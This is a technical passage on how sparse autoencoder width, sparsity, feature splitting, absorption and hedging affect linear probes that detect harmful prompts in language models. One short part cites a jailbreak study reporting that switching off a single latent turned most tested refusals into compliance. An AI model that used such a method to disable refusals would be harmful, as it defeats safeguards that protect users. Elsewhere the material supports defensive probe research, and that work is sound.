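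In the running example, the probe reads one token per prompt, and about 50 latents fire on that token. A thousand prompts therefore give about 50,000 nonzero values, so at most about 50,000 different latents can be active. That leaves at least 95% of the columns in the million-latent dictionary empty.

In a rough model where prompts are independent and every latent fires equally often, a latent in the narrow dictionary fires on 50/16,384 of prompts, or 0.3%, and about 15,600 of the 16,384 latents fire at least once in 1,000 prompts. A latent in the wide dictionary fires on 0.005% of prompts, and about 48,800 latents fire at least once in those 1,000 prompts. Widening the dictionary 64-fold therefore only about triples the number of usable columns. For a given L0, equal firing rates maximize the expected number of active latents, so real dictionaries should have fewer.

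A latent that fires on none of the probe's prompts leaves an empty column in the probe's inputs, but that latent isn't necessarily dead. The training logs in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) record how many latents are active on each input and, separately, whether each latent has fired in the last ten million token occurrences. Fewer than 0.025% of latents had not fired in that window. A dictionary with so few dead latents can still leave most of its columns empty on a thousand prompts.

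Swain and Dutta (2026) counted the active latents on safety prompts in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, a study of latents silenced by jailbreaks. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one of the model's layers from its input. Gemma-2-2B's transcoders have 425,984 latents across 26 layers, and 2,301 of those latents (0.5%) were active on 86,157 prompts. For Qwen3-8B, 35,831 of about 5.9 million were active (0.6%). These counts are too low because they kept only the 100 most active latents per prompt at each layer.

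Ridge-penalized logistic probes were trained to separate benign prompts from harmful ones that Gemma-2-2B had refused. A probe on all 2,301 active latents had an AUC of 0.668, and a probe on 50 selected latents had an AUC of 0.657. Their balanced accuracies were 0.637 and 0.638, respectively. The other 2,251 latents therefore added about one point of AUC at most. But with roughly 50,000 training prompts, even the larger probe had more than 20 examples per latent, so the comparison doesn't show how much extra latents would hurt a probe trained on only 1,000 labels. Neither probe separated the prompts well, and a probe on all active Qwen3-8B latents scored 0.421, worse than guessing.

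Whether a column is empty also depends on which tokens the probe reads. Swain and Dutta measured zero activation for one Gemma-2-2B latent on the refused prompts, because it fires while the model writes its answer. A probe that reads only the prompt would get no signal from this latent, even though switching it off turned 82% of the tested refusals into compliance.

### Latents that fire too rarely to learn from

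A latent can be a perfect sign of harm and still be useless if it is rare. If it fires on a fraction $q$ of harmful prompts, the chance that it fires at least once among the 500 harmful training prompts is

$$1-(1-q)^{500}.$$

| Share of harmful prompts $q$ | Expected firings in 500 | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5 | 99% | 3% |
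| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 5% | under 0.1% |

A probe can learn very little from a latent that fires only once. With balanced classes, a latent unrelated to harm that fires once has a 50% chance of firing on a harmful prompt. Swain and Dutta encountered this problem when they ranked latents by the difference in mean activation between refused and benign prompts. Each of their top 50 had fired on only one to three refused prompts and on no benign ones. They then required each latent to fire on at least ten refused prompts, which cut the 2,301 active latents to 149.

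The other 2,152 latents therefore appeared on at most nine of the 19,739 refused prompts, a rate below 0.05%. At that rate, each would have at most about a one-in-five chance of appearing in a sample of 500 such prompts. The true rates may be higher, because firings outside the top 100 were not recorded.

At a fixed L0, latents fire less often on average as the dictionary widens, because the average firing rate is L0 divided by the width. Lieberum and colleagues measured firing rates in Gemma Scope over 20,000 sequences of ordinary text, using SAEs trained at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the same sparsity penalty and widths from 16,384 to 524,288. Most latents fired less often in the wider SAEs, but a cluster that fired extremely often remained. A probe on a wide dictionary therefore has a few inputs that are often nonzero and very many that are almost always zero.

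### Effective dimension

Even the number of active latents overstates how many independent directions the probe can fit. Two latents whose activations are perfectly correlated give it only one direction, and a ridge penalty largely prevents it from using directions along which the prompts hardly vary.

Moakher, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory*, derive the large-sample error of ridge regression on any fixed set of features that meets their assumptions. Let $\mu_i$ be the variances along the principal directions of the features, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty added to the average squared error. In the notation used here, the error due to label noise is

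$$s^2\,\frac{D}{n-D}, \qquad D=\sum_i\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\kappa}\right)^2,$$

where $D$ is the effective dimension and $\kappa$ is the penalty after a correction for the limited sample:

$$\kappa = \lambda + \frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\kappa}.$$

A direction with variance far above $\kappa$ adds about 1 to $D$, and one far below adds almost nothing. An empty column adds exactly zero. If the number of independent directions among the features (their rank) is smaller than the number of examples, $D$ approaches that rank as the penalty shrinks to zero.

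Moakher and colleagues show the difference between rank and column count with echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random weights and a trained output layer. When they increased the number of units past the number of training examples, ordinary random projections showed a clear error peak, but a linear echo state network showed none because its units were nearly redundant and the effective rank stayed low.

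The earlier example has 1,000 labels, 20 directions of variance 1, and 16,364 of variance 0.001. With $\lambda = 0.082$, the formula gives a $\kappa$ of 0.1 and a $D$ of about 18, so noise adds about as much error as it would in an unpenalized fit on 18 columns. If the dictionary grows to 1,048,576 columns and the small variances stay the same, $D$ falls to about 5, because the added columns act like a heavier penalty and raise $\kappa$ to 1.14. This also shrinks the signal more. If the signal lies entirely in the 20 large directions, the error from shrinking it rises from under 1% of the signal's variance to about 28%. So a lower effective dimension isn't always an improvement, and a wide dictionary may hurt the probe by shrinking the signal instead of by overfitting.

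The derivation assumes that every smooth function of the features stays close to its average, which is doubtful for latents that are usually zero and occasionally large. The usual way to show that features meet this assumption is to start with inputs that meet it and apply a map without jumps, but Gemma Scope's latents jump from zero to a threshold value when they switch on. The effective dimension is a better guide than the width, but the exact values for an SAE probe could differ from those derived.

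### Probing the reconstruction

A linear probe on the reconstruction $\hat a$ is, as shown earlier, a special case of a probe on all latents. Even when both could express the same rule, they can generalize differently from the same labels. Ridge predictions depend on the features only through the dot products between prompts. For prompts with latents $z$ and $z'$, and with $d_j$ for the decoder direction of latent $j$, these are

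$$z\cdot z'=\sum_j z_j z'_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat a\cdot\hat a'=\sum_{j,k} z_j z'_k\,(d_j\cdot d_k)$$

if the decoder's constant offset is left out. Suppose one prompt activates a single latent with value 1, and another prompt activates a different latent with value 1. Gemma Scope's decoder directions have length 1, and the two here might have a dot product of 0.9. The prompts then have a similarity of 0.9 in the reconstruction and 0 in the latents. A harmful label on one prompt raises the score of the other when the probe reads reconstructions, and does nothing when it reads latents. This makes latents worse for spreading a label across similar requests and better for separating similar requests with different labels.

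Widening the dictionary brings $\hat a$ closer to the original activation, so a probe on reconstructions should come to resemble a dense probe. Lieberum and colleagues report that wider SAEs reconstruct better at a given L0. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fit a curve to Gemma Scope's dictionaries at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, choosing those with an L0 near 60. With $p$ for the width, the unexplained share of the variance is about

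$$0.186 + 2.708\,p^{-0.317}.$$

They also trained a linear map to predict the SAE's error from the original activation. The part that the map could not predict stayed near 12.2% of the variance at every width. Their fits imply these values:

| Width | Total unexplained | Linearly predictable part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| 65,536 | 26.7% | 14.5% | 12.2% |
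| 262,144 | 23.8% | 11.6% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |

Widening the dictionary from 16,384 to a million latents recovers about 9% of the variance, and the fitted curve levels off with 18.6% unexplained. All of the improvement is in the linearly predictable part of the error, which Engels and colleagues take as a sign that the SAE is mostly failing to learn some large linear subspaces. A dense probe can read those subspaces directly. Wide dictionaries also tend to have trouble with the same tokens as narrow ones, so a wider dictionary is unlikely to reconstruct a prompt well if the narrow one reconstructs it very poorly.

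These figures are averages over ordinary text, and Engels and colleagues used only tokens after position 200. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error in the residual stream, the running activation that these SAEs read, rises with token position before leveling off, so short prompts may lose less variance. The averages also can't show whether the missing variance contains evidence of harm.

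Researchers can hold the sparsity penalty fixed instead of L0. In principle, the extra latents in a wider dictionary could then lower the reconstruction error or reduce the number of active latents per token. Gemma Scope includes a series built for this comparison, with matching penalties at every width up to 524,288. At one of those penalties, the SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B all have an L0 of about 50, so fixing the penalty is nearly the same as fixing L0, and greater width mainly improves reconstruction. The million-latent SAEs are outside the series because Lieberum and colleagues trained them with a different range of penalties.

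### Pooling over the prompt

Many probes combine latents from the whole prompt instead of using only the last token. A common method takes each latent's maximum over the tokens, so a latent counts as active if it fires anywhere in the prompt. With 100 tokens and an L0 of 50, the probe's input could have up to 5,000 nonzero entries, compared with 50 for a last-token probe.

Max pooling adds far more active latents to the wide dictionary than to the narrow one. Under the same rough model as before, 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens give each latent 100,000 chances to fire. The number of active latents rises from about 15,600 to all 16,384 in the narrow dictionary, and from about 48,800 to just over a million in the wide one. The real increase must be smaller, because tokens in the same prompt share a topic and repeat many latents. Still, the wide dictionary might have about three times as many active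 columns as the narrow one on the last token, and closer to the full 64 times as many with max pooling.

Sums and averages are nonzero in the same columns as the maximum, because latents are never negative. Only their values differ; a sum, for example, grows with the length of the prompt.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen et al., 2025) tests pooling on jailbreak, harmful-prompt and toxicity detection with Gemma 2 models. It uses Gemma Scope widths of 16K and 65K for the 2B model and 16K and 131K for the 9B models. The paper's preferred method sums each latent over all tokens, then replaces the sum with 1 if it exceeds 1 and with 0 otherwise. This cutoff removes weak activations, including some that would have added nearly empty columns. Classifiers on these features beat a dense probe on the last token, but some of the advantage could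 come from pooling, since the SAE classifiers used every token.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which compares latents across languages, scripts and rewordings in Gemma-3-27B, gives a reason to be careful with max pooling. Its max-pooled measurements saturated near 1.0 and no longer cleanly separated the test conditions from their baselines, whereas last-token readings did separate them. The study's main pattern was nearly identical at dictionary widths of 16K and 262K, although that analysis did not involve a safety probe.

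### When the encoder picks the wrong latents

So far, the latents' values have been taken as given. They come from an encoder that makes one pass over the activation, and the encoder can choose a poor set of latents even when the dictionary contains a good one. The alternative is to solve for the latents separately on each input, with the dictionary fixed:

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12\lVert a-W_{\text{dec}}z\rVert_2^2+\beta\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

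Here $\beta$ sets the sparsity, and the decoder's offset has already been subtracted from $a$. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an SAE gives up some precision to avoid this repeated optimization. This loss of precision is called the amortization gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best sparse code for every activation.

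A single-pass encoder can make errors when dictionary directions overlap. If two directions have a dot product of 0.8 and the activation consists of the first direction alone, an encoder that takes dot products with both gets 1 and 0.8. A threshold below 0.8 turns on the second latent when it isn't needed, and a higher threshold misses that latent when it is present at 0.8. An iterative method can assign the whole activation to the first latent and, since nothing is left over, keep the second at zero.

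*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters using artificial activations generated from known concepts. There were more concepts than activation dimensions, and only a few concepts were present at once. The label depended on whether one concept's value exceeded 0.5. That concept appeared only with one half of the other concepts in training and only with the other half in the out-of-distribution test.

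One experiment compared SAEs with FISTA, an algorithm that solves the sparse coding problem by repeatedly adjusting all the latents and setting small ones to zero. When FISTA was given the true dictionary, probes on its latents had an out-of-distribution accuracy of about 0.97 with 50 to 10,000 concepts. When FISTA had to learn its own dictionary, accuracy reached 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the raw activations. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

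To test whether the encoder was the problem, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The correlation between recovered and true concepts, where 1 is perfect, stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most SAEs, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for FISTA with its own learned dictionary. In an appendix, they report that replacing the encoder gave consistent gains, especially out of distribution, but these were small next to the remaining gap, which came mainly from wrong directions in the SAEs' dictionaries.

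The encoders also did badly at 5,000 concepts. When ten concepts were present, a TopK SAE activated about the right number of latents, but only 3% of those were correct. Learning the dictionary with FISTA also failed at that size, so per-example optimization does not by itself solve the problem for very wide dictionaries.

The differences were much smaller on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on eight text datasets covering subjects such as professions, product reviews and news. The table gives average test accuracy.

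| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, 2,048 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| FISTA with its own dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and beat raw activations on six. FISTA also used a different dictionary, so its 1.2-point lead over the SAE doesn't measure encoder error alone. The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, compared with 4 billion for Gemma Scope's smallest. All eight tests were in-distribution, so they didn't cover the kind of shift where the largest failures occurred in the artificial data.

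Engels and colleagues tested Gemma Scope's encoders by replacing them with a greedy search that chose the same number of latents for each activation, while keeping the decoders fixed. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, so a better encoder improves reconstruction only slightly for these well-trained SAEs. It could still affect a latent probe more, because two sets of latents can reconstruct an activation almost equally well but give the probe different inputs.

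None of these experiments isolates the effect of width on encoder error. In the artificial data, the dictionary grew along with the number of true concepts, and the classification tests used one width per model. Wider dictionaries probably make the encoder's task harder when they contain more nearly parallel directions, because more latents can then represent the same part of an activation.

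## How latents split, absorb and merge as width changes

Researchers train each width separately, and the sparsity penalty leads to different latents when there is room for more of them, so a wide dictionary is not simply a narrow one with latents added. Some latents in the wide dictionary represent things the narrow one misses. Others divide concepts the narrow one already covers, which can make those concepts harder for a probe to learn from few labels.

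### How much of a wider dictionary is new

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask measured how many latents are new by copying them from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They used SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They compared each latent in the 1,536-wide SAE with the most similar decoder direction in the 768-wide SAE, and called the latent "novel" if the cosine similarity was 0.7 or less and a "reconstruction" latent otherwise. They then added each latent on its own to the smaller SAE and checked whether the reconstruction error fell.

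| Latents in the 1,536-wide SAE | Number | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE lowers its error because they represent something it lacks. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE has a similarity of only 0.35. Adding most reconstruction latents raises the error because the smaller SAE then represents the same thing twice. Adding all 657 novel latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, about half of the gap between the two SAEs.

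By these counts, 43% of the wider dictionary is new, although Bussmann and Leask's own summary puts the share at about 35%. Both figures are rough. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and about a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues later compared SAEs of equal width in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) and found that 6% of latents still had no close match, so some apparent novelty is probably due to randomness in training. They also found both kinds of latent in Gemma Scope when comparing widths of 16,384 and 32,768, but had to lower the threshold to 0.4.

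Novel latents can add new signal for a probe, which is the favourable case in the regression models. Reconstruction latents mostly rearrange signal that was already available. For example, the 768-wide SAE has one latent for weekdays, while the 49,152-wide SAE has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The weekday latent's direction is close to the average of the individual days' directions.

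Other latents combine concepts instead of dividing them. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can cover them with six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, so only one fires. Combined latents could help a safety probe. With separate latents for weapons and for instructions, a linear probe can only add their values, so a long discussion of weapons with no instructions might score higher than a short request for weapons instructions. A latent for instructions about weapons would avoid that problem.

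### Why sparsity splits a broad latent

Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that an optimal dictionary can't keep the broad latent alongside the specific ones.

The proof concerns an idealized SAE that minimizes squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latent values, with every dictionary direction fixed at length 1. At an optimum, no small change to the latents can lower this loss. Dorrell derives from this a condition on how latents can relate to each other. For two latents $j$ and $k$ whose directions have cosine similarity $\cos\theta_{jk}$, it requires

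$$-\cos\theta_{jk} \in \Big[\min_{z_j=0} u_k,\ \max_{z_j=0} u_k\Big], \qquad u_k = \frac{z_k-\bar z_k}{\bar z_k}.$$

Here $\bar z_k$ is the average value of latent $k$, so $u_k$ equals $-1$ whenever latent $k$ is off. The minimum and maximum cover only the inputs on which latent $j$ is off.

Suppose latent $j$ fires on dogs and latent $k$ fires on labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so $u_k$ is always $-1$ and the interval shrinks to a single point. The condition then requires $\cos\theta_{jk}=1$, so the two latents have the same direction and aren't distinct. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that fires only when another one does.

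Splitting the dog latent into one latent per breed removes the conflict. When the labrador latent is off, the poodle latent is sometimes on, so the interval extends from $-1$ to some positive number. If no breed appears in more than half of the inputs, the interval covers everything from $-1$ to 1, and the condition holds for any directions. Another solution, called feature absorption, keeps the dog latent but turns it off for any breed that has its own latent.

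If two latents with perpendicular directions both fire with value 1 on an input, the penalty is proportional to 2, but a single latent that points directly at their sum needs a value of only $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41). Given enough spare latents, an SAE can keep reducing its penalty in this way, so splitting doesn't stop at any level of detail that a person would find natural. Dorrell shows that, in the limit of a very wide dictionary, an optimal solution has one latent for each data point, or one for each group of points that lie along the same ray from a central point.

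Dorrell also tested the condition on a real SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared on code and on French and German text, so latents that avoid this kind of overlap on the SAE's training data may overlap on unfamiliar data. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and it assumes a perfect encoder and a penalty on the latents' values. Gemma Scope instead penalizes the number of active latents. Dorrell's proof doesn't cover that penalty, but the same pressure should exist, because replacing two active latents with one reduces the penalty even more.

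### Gaps in broad latents

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave absorption its name and proved that it can lower an SAE's loss. Their standard example is the concept "starts with S" and the word "short". Let $f_1$ be the direction for the general concept and $f_2$ a perpendicular direction for the specific one, which never appears without the general one. They consider two latents with these encoder and decoder directions:

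| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $f_1-\delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Specific latent | $f_2$ | $f_2+\delta f_1$ |

With $\delta=0$, each latent represents one concept. With $\delta=1$, absorption is complete. When the activation is $f_1+f_2$, the general latent has value $1-\delta$ and the specific latent has value 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2+\delta f_1) = f_1+f_2,$$

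which is exact for any $\delta$. The average sum of the latent values is

$$P_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta) + P_{\text{general only}},$$

so more absorption always means a lower penalty. If the general concept appears in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1. With all directions fixed at length 1, the average falls to about 0.27, so absorption still lowers the loss.

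Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in small SAEs trained on artificial data. When four concepts appeared independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When one concept appeared only alongside a more general one, the general concept's latent stopped firing on inputs with both. Absorption was partial when the general concept's strength varied. With both concepts at full strength, the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, and it turned off when the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents also showed absorption, because it frees one of them to represent something else.

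*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example of a gap that appears in what a latent fires on as width increases. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. At a width of 300, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. At a width of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily", which now has its own latent.

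Chanin and colleagues counted such gaps in a full-sized model using the first letters of words, because the correct labels are unambiguous. They trained dense probes on Gemma 2 2B to recognize each letter, and compared them with the best single latent for each letter in Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k and 65k latents. No SAE matched the dense probes. One latent in a 16k SAE seems to fire on words that start with S and has an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" does. The "short" latent's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the S direction as the first latent's does, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off greatly lowered the model's confidence that the word starts with S, but had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues first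 removed the S component from its direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the dense probe correctly assigns to a letter. A word counts as absorbed if the dense probe gets it right, all of the letter's main latents are off, and one other latent clearly supplies the letter. The rate was higher in the 65k SAEs than in the 16k ones, and higher at low L0. It probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a word together.

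*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure to those cases and applied it to more than 200 SAEs with widths of 4k, 16k and 65k. Absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues report a rate of 0.49 at a width of 65k and an L0 of 40 for BatchTopK, a common design that fixes the average number of active latents per token. So absorption affected roughly half of the first-letter information in a dictionary much narrower than the widest public ones.

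L0 affects which mistakes a single latent makes. Chanin and colleagues found that at low L0 the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while at high L0 they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. If a latent for harmful requests behaved the same way, it would miss more requests in a very sparse SAE and raise more false alarms in a less sparse one.

Training the SAE on more data doesn't seem to reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often had less absorption than the 500-million-token version. This fits the proof, in which absorption is a better solution to the training problem rather than a sign of unfinished training.

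These rates were measured on first letters, which have little to do with safety, so they may not carry over to harmful requests. But absorption can occur whenever a specific concept nearly always comes with a more general one. Nerve agents and pipe bombs are both weapons, so a "weapons" latent could fail to activate on either.

### Mixed concepts in narrow dictionaries

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study what happens when an SAE has too few latents to give correlated concepts one each. Take the same two concepts as before, with the general one in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, but allow only one latent. If its direction is a unit vector $l$ and its value is $l\cdot a$, the average squared error is

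$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}(l\cdot a)^2.$$

When $l=f_1$, the SAE reconstructs the general concept perfectly but misses the specific one completely, for an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, about 0.038, when $l$ is proportional to $f_1+0.24f_2$. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment with these probabilities, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific concept as of the general one, close to the calculated 0.24. They call this mixing feature hedging.

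A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging in this case, because the specific concept never appears without the general one, so adding it to the general latent doesn't make that latent fire more often. Dorrell's theory also implies that if an optimal dictionary has a dog latent but no labrador latent, the dog latent must include some of the labrador direction. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. When two concepts tend not to appear together, a latent for one includes a negative amount of the other.

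| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Relationship needed | One concept implies another | Any correlation |
| Latents available | Enough for both concepts | Too few |
| Effect on the general latent | Stops firing on some cases | Includes part of another concept |
| In a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had included concepts that now have their own latents, its direction should move away from them. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 on Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 and below, but it was still present at 65,536. In one SAE, a new latent fired on links to style sheets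 in web pages. The old latent that changed most was for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use for several kinds of link, including these.

For a safety probe, hedging means that a "weapons" latent might also respond slightly to military history. If the dictionary has no separate latent for military history, a probe on the latents cannot directly subtract it. This is a reason to use a wider dictionary, but most of the measured improvement came at widths below 16,384 latents, the size of the narrow dictionary in the running example. Widening that dictionary to a million latents probably reduces hedging further, but by less.

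### What splitting does to a ridge probe

A small example shows how splitting affects a probe. Suppose a concept is present in all 500 harmful training prompts and absent from the harmless ones, and that its presence should add 1 to the score. A narrow dictionary has one latent for it, which fires with value 1 on all 500. A wide dictionary has 20 latents for different subtypes, each firing on 25 prompts, with no overlap. The probe minimizes the summed squared error plus a ridge penalty of $50w^2$ for each weight. For a latent that fires on $n_j$ prompts, it minimizes

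$$n_j(1-w)^2 + 50w^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{n_j}{n_j+50}.$$

The broad latent keeps 500/550 (91%) of its true weight, while each split latent keeps 25/75 (33%). A split latent for a subtype that appears in only five prompts would keep 9%, and one for a subtype that appears in none would get no weight, whereas the broad latent would have applied 91% of the true weight to that unseen subtype.

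Exact copies have the opposite effect. Since ridge spreads weight over identical columns, 20 copies of the broad latent together keep 500/502.5 of the true weight, or 99.5%. In general, $m$ exact copies divide the effective penalty by $m$, while $m$ equal splits with no overlap multiply it by $m$. Whether a wider dictionary strengthens or weakens the penalty therefore depends on whether the harm-related latents fire on the same prompts, as well as on how many there are.

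The dictionary could also keep the broad latent alongside the 20 specific ones. Let $b$ be the broad latent's weight and $c$ the weight of each specific latent. With $m$ specific latents, the probe minimizes

$$500(1-b-c)^2 + 50(b^2+mc^2),$$

and setting both derivatives to zero gives $b=mc$. A subtype from the training set gets $b+c$, and a new one gets $b$ alone, so the new subtype has $m/(m+1)$ of the effect. With 20 specific latents, that is 95%. Lasso would put all the weight on the broad latent, because a unit of weight there improves the score on all 500 prompts, while the same improvement from the specific latents takes 20 units. A new subtype would then get the same score as the familiar ones.

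Absorption removes this protection. Suppose five of the 20 subtypes have their own latents and the broad latent fires only on the other 375 prompts. The broad latent keeps 375/425 of its weight, or 88%, and each of the five absorbing latents keeps 33%. If a new subtype appears in testing and the dictionary has no latent for it, the broad latent fires and the subtype gets 88% of its true score. If the dictionary does have a latent for it, the broad latent is off and the specific latent has no weight because it never fired in training, so neither contributes to the score.

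| Latents for the concept | Familiar subtypes | New subtype |
|---|---|---|
| One broad latent | 91% | 91% |
| 20 exact copies of it | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 20 splits with no overlap | 33% | 0% |
| Broad latent and 20 specific ones | 91% | 87% |
| Broad latent with five subtypes absorbed | 88% or 33% | 88% or 0% |

These percentages overstate the harm in one respect, because reducing every harmful score from 0.91 to 0.33 doesn't change the AUC if harmless prompts still score zero. A new harmful subtype that also scores zero does lower it. The reduction in scores matters once ridge regression can put weight on other latents. For example, it might put more weight on a broad latent for a blunt or demanding tone, because that latent fires on most of the harmful training prompts and needs only one weight.

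A researcher can also lower the penalty from 50 to 2.5. The split latents then keep 91% of their weights, but label noise adds 20 times as much variance to each weight as it does for the broad latent. Each split latent would keep 93% of its effect at the original penalty if it fired with value 5, which would match the strength of the "short" latent relative to the broad one. Neither change helps with a subtype that never appeared in training.

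When a latent splits, a k-sparse probe can miss part of the concept even if all of it appeared in training. If a broad latent that covers all the harmful prompts splits into 20 latents that each cover an equal share, a probe restricted to 16 of them can cover at most 80% of the prompts. A probe restricted to one covers 5%.

Probing the reconstruction avoids the problem in this example. The decoder directions of the absorbing latents contain the general concept, so the reconstruction for each subtype is $f_{\text{general}}+f_{\text{subtype}}$. If the general and subtype directions are all perpendicular and the reconstruction is exact, ridge on the reconstruction gives the same scores as ridge on a broad latent and 20 specific ones. The effect on a new subtype is 95% of the effect on familiar ones, even if no latent for the general concept fires. The same holds for a dense probe. Splitting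 and absorption can therefore hurt a probe on latents even when the reconstruction loses no information.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues developed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to keep broad latents in wide dictionaries. They choose a series of sizes, and the SAE must reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first latents up to each size. The loss adds up the errors:

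$$\sum_{r\,\in\,\{r_1,\dots,p\}} \lVert a-\hat a_{1:r}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat a_{1:r}$ is the reconstruction from the first $r$ latents. Their 65,536-latent SAE also had to work with its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents.

The first 2,048 latents of a Matryoshka SAE have to reconstruct every input on their own, so they tend to represent general concepts. For example, they might include a latent for "starts with S" but not one for "short". If the "starts with S" latent stopped firing on "short", the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents would lose the S direction for that word. The training loss penalizes this error at every size that excludes the "short" latent, whereas an ordinary SAE has no such penalty because its "short" latent supplies the missing direction.

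Bussmann and colleagues compared the two designs on Gemma 2 2B, at a width of 65k and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE's slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since it can't use splitting and absorption as freely. Training with five sizes took about 50% longer. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue and still had a latent for female names that had no gaps.

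They also tested single-latent probes on 35 classification tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, using the most relevant latent for each task. Matryoshka SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 tested, and better than all the other designs at low L0. As width grew from 4k to 16k and 65k, Matryoshka SAEs stayed level or improved on nearly all of the paper's measures, while the other designs often got worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption and single-latent probing when L0 was between 40 and 200. Single-latent tests depend heavily on whether a broad latent exists, so the advantage could be smaller for a probe that uses every latent.

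The advantage also appears on artificial data with known concepts. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs had the best probing scores and matched the true concepts most closely, despite poor reconstruction. Their scores fell at low L0, apparently because many latents were dead. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares a Matryoshka SAE with a newer design at a width of 32k and an L0 of 40. The two had similar probing results at layer 12, but the Matryoshka SAE did better at layer 20.

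However, the smallest nested dictionary is itself a narrow SAE, and hedging is worst in narrow SAEs. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss so that the two effects would partly cancel. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and five nested sizes, they multiplied the weight by a constant for each step down in size. A constant of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. A constant of about 0.75 gave better probing scores than either, with absorption still low. They don't expect a single constant to remove both problems for every concept.

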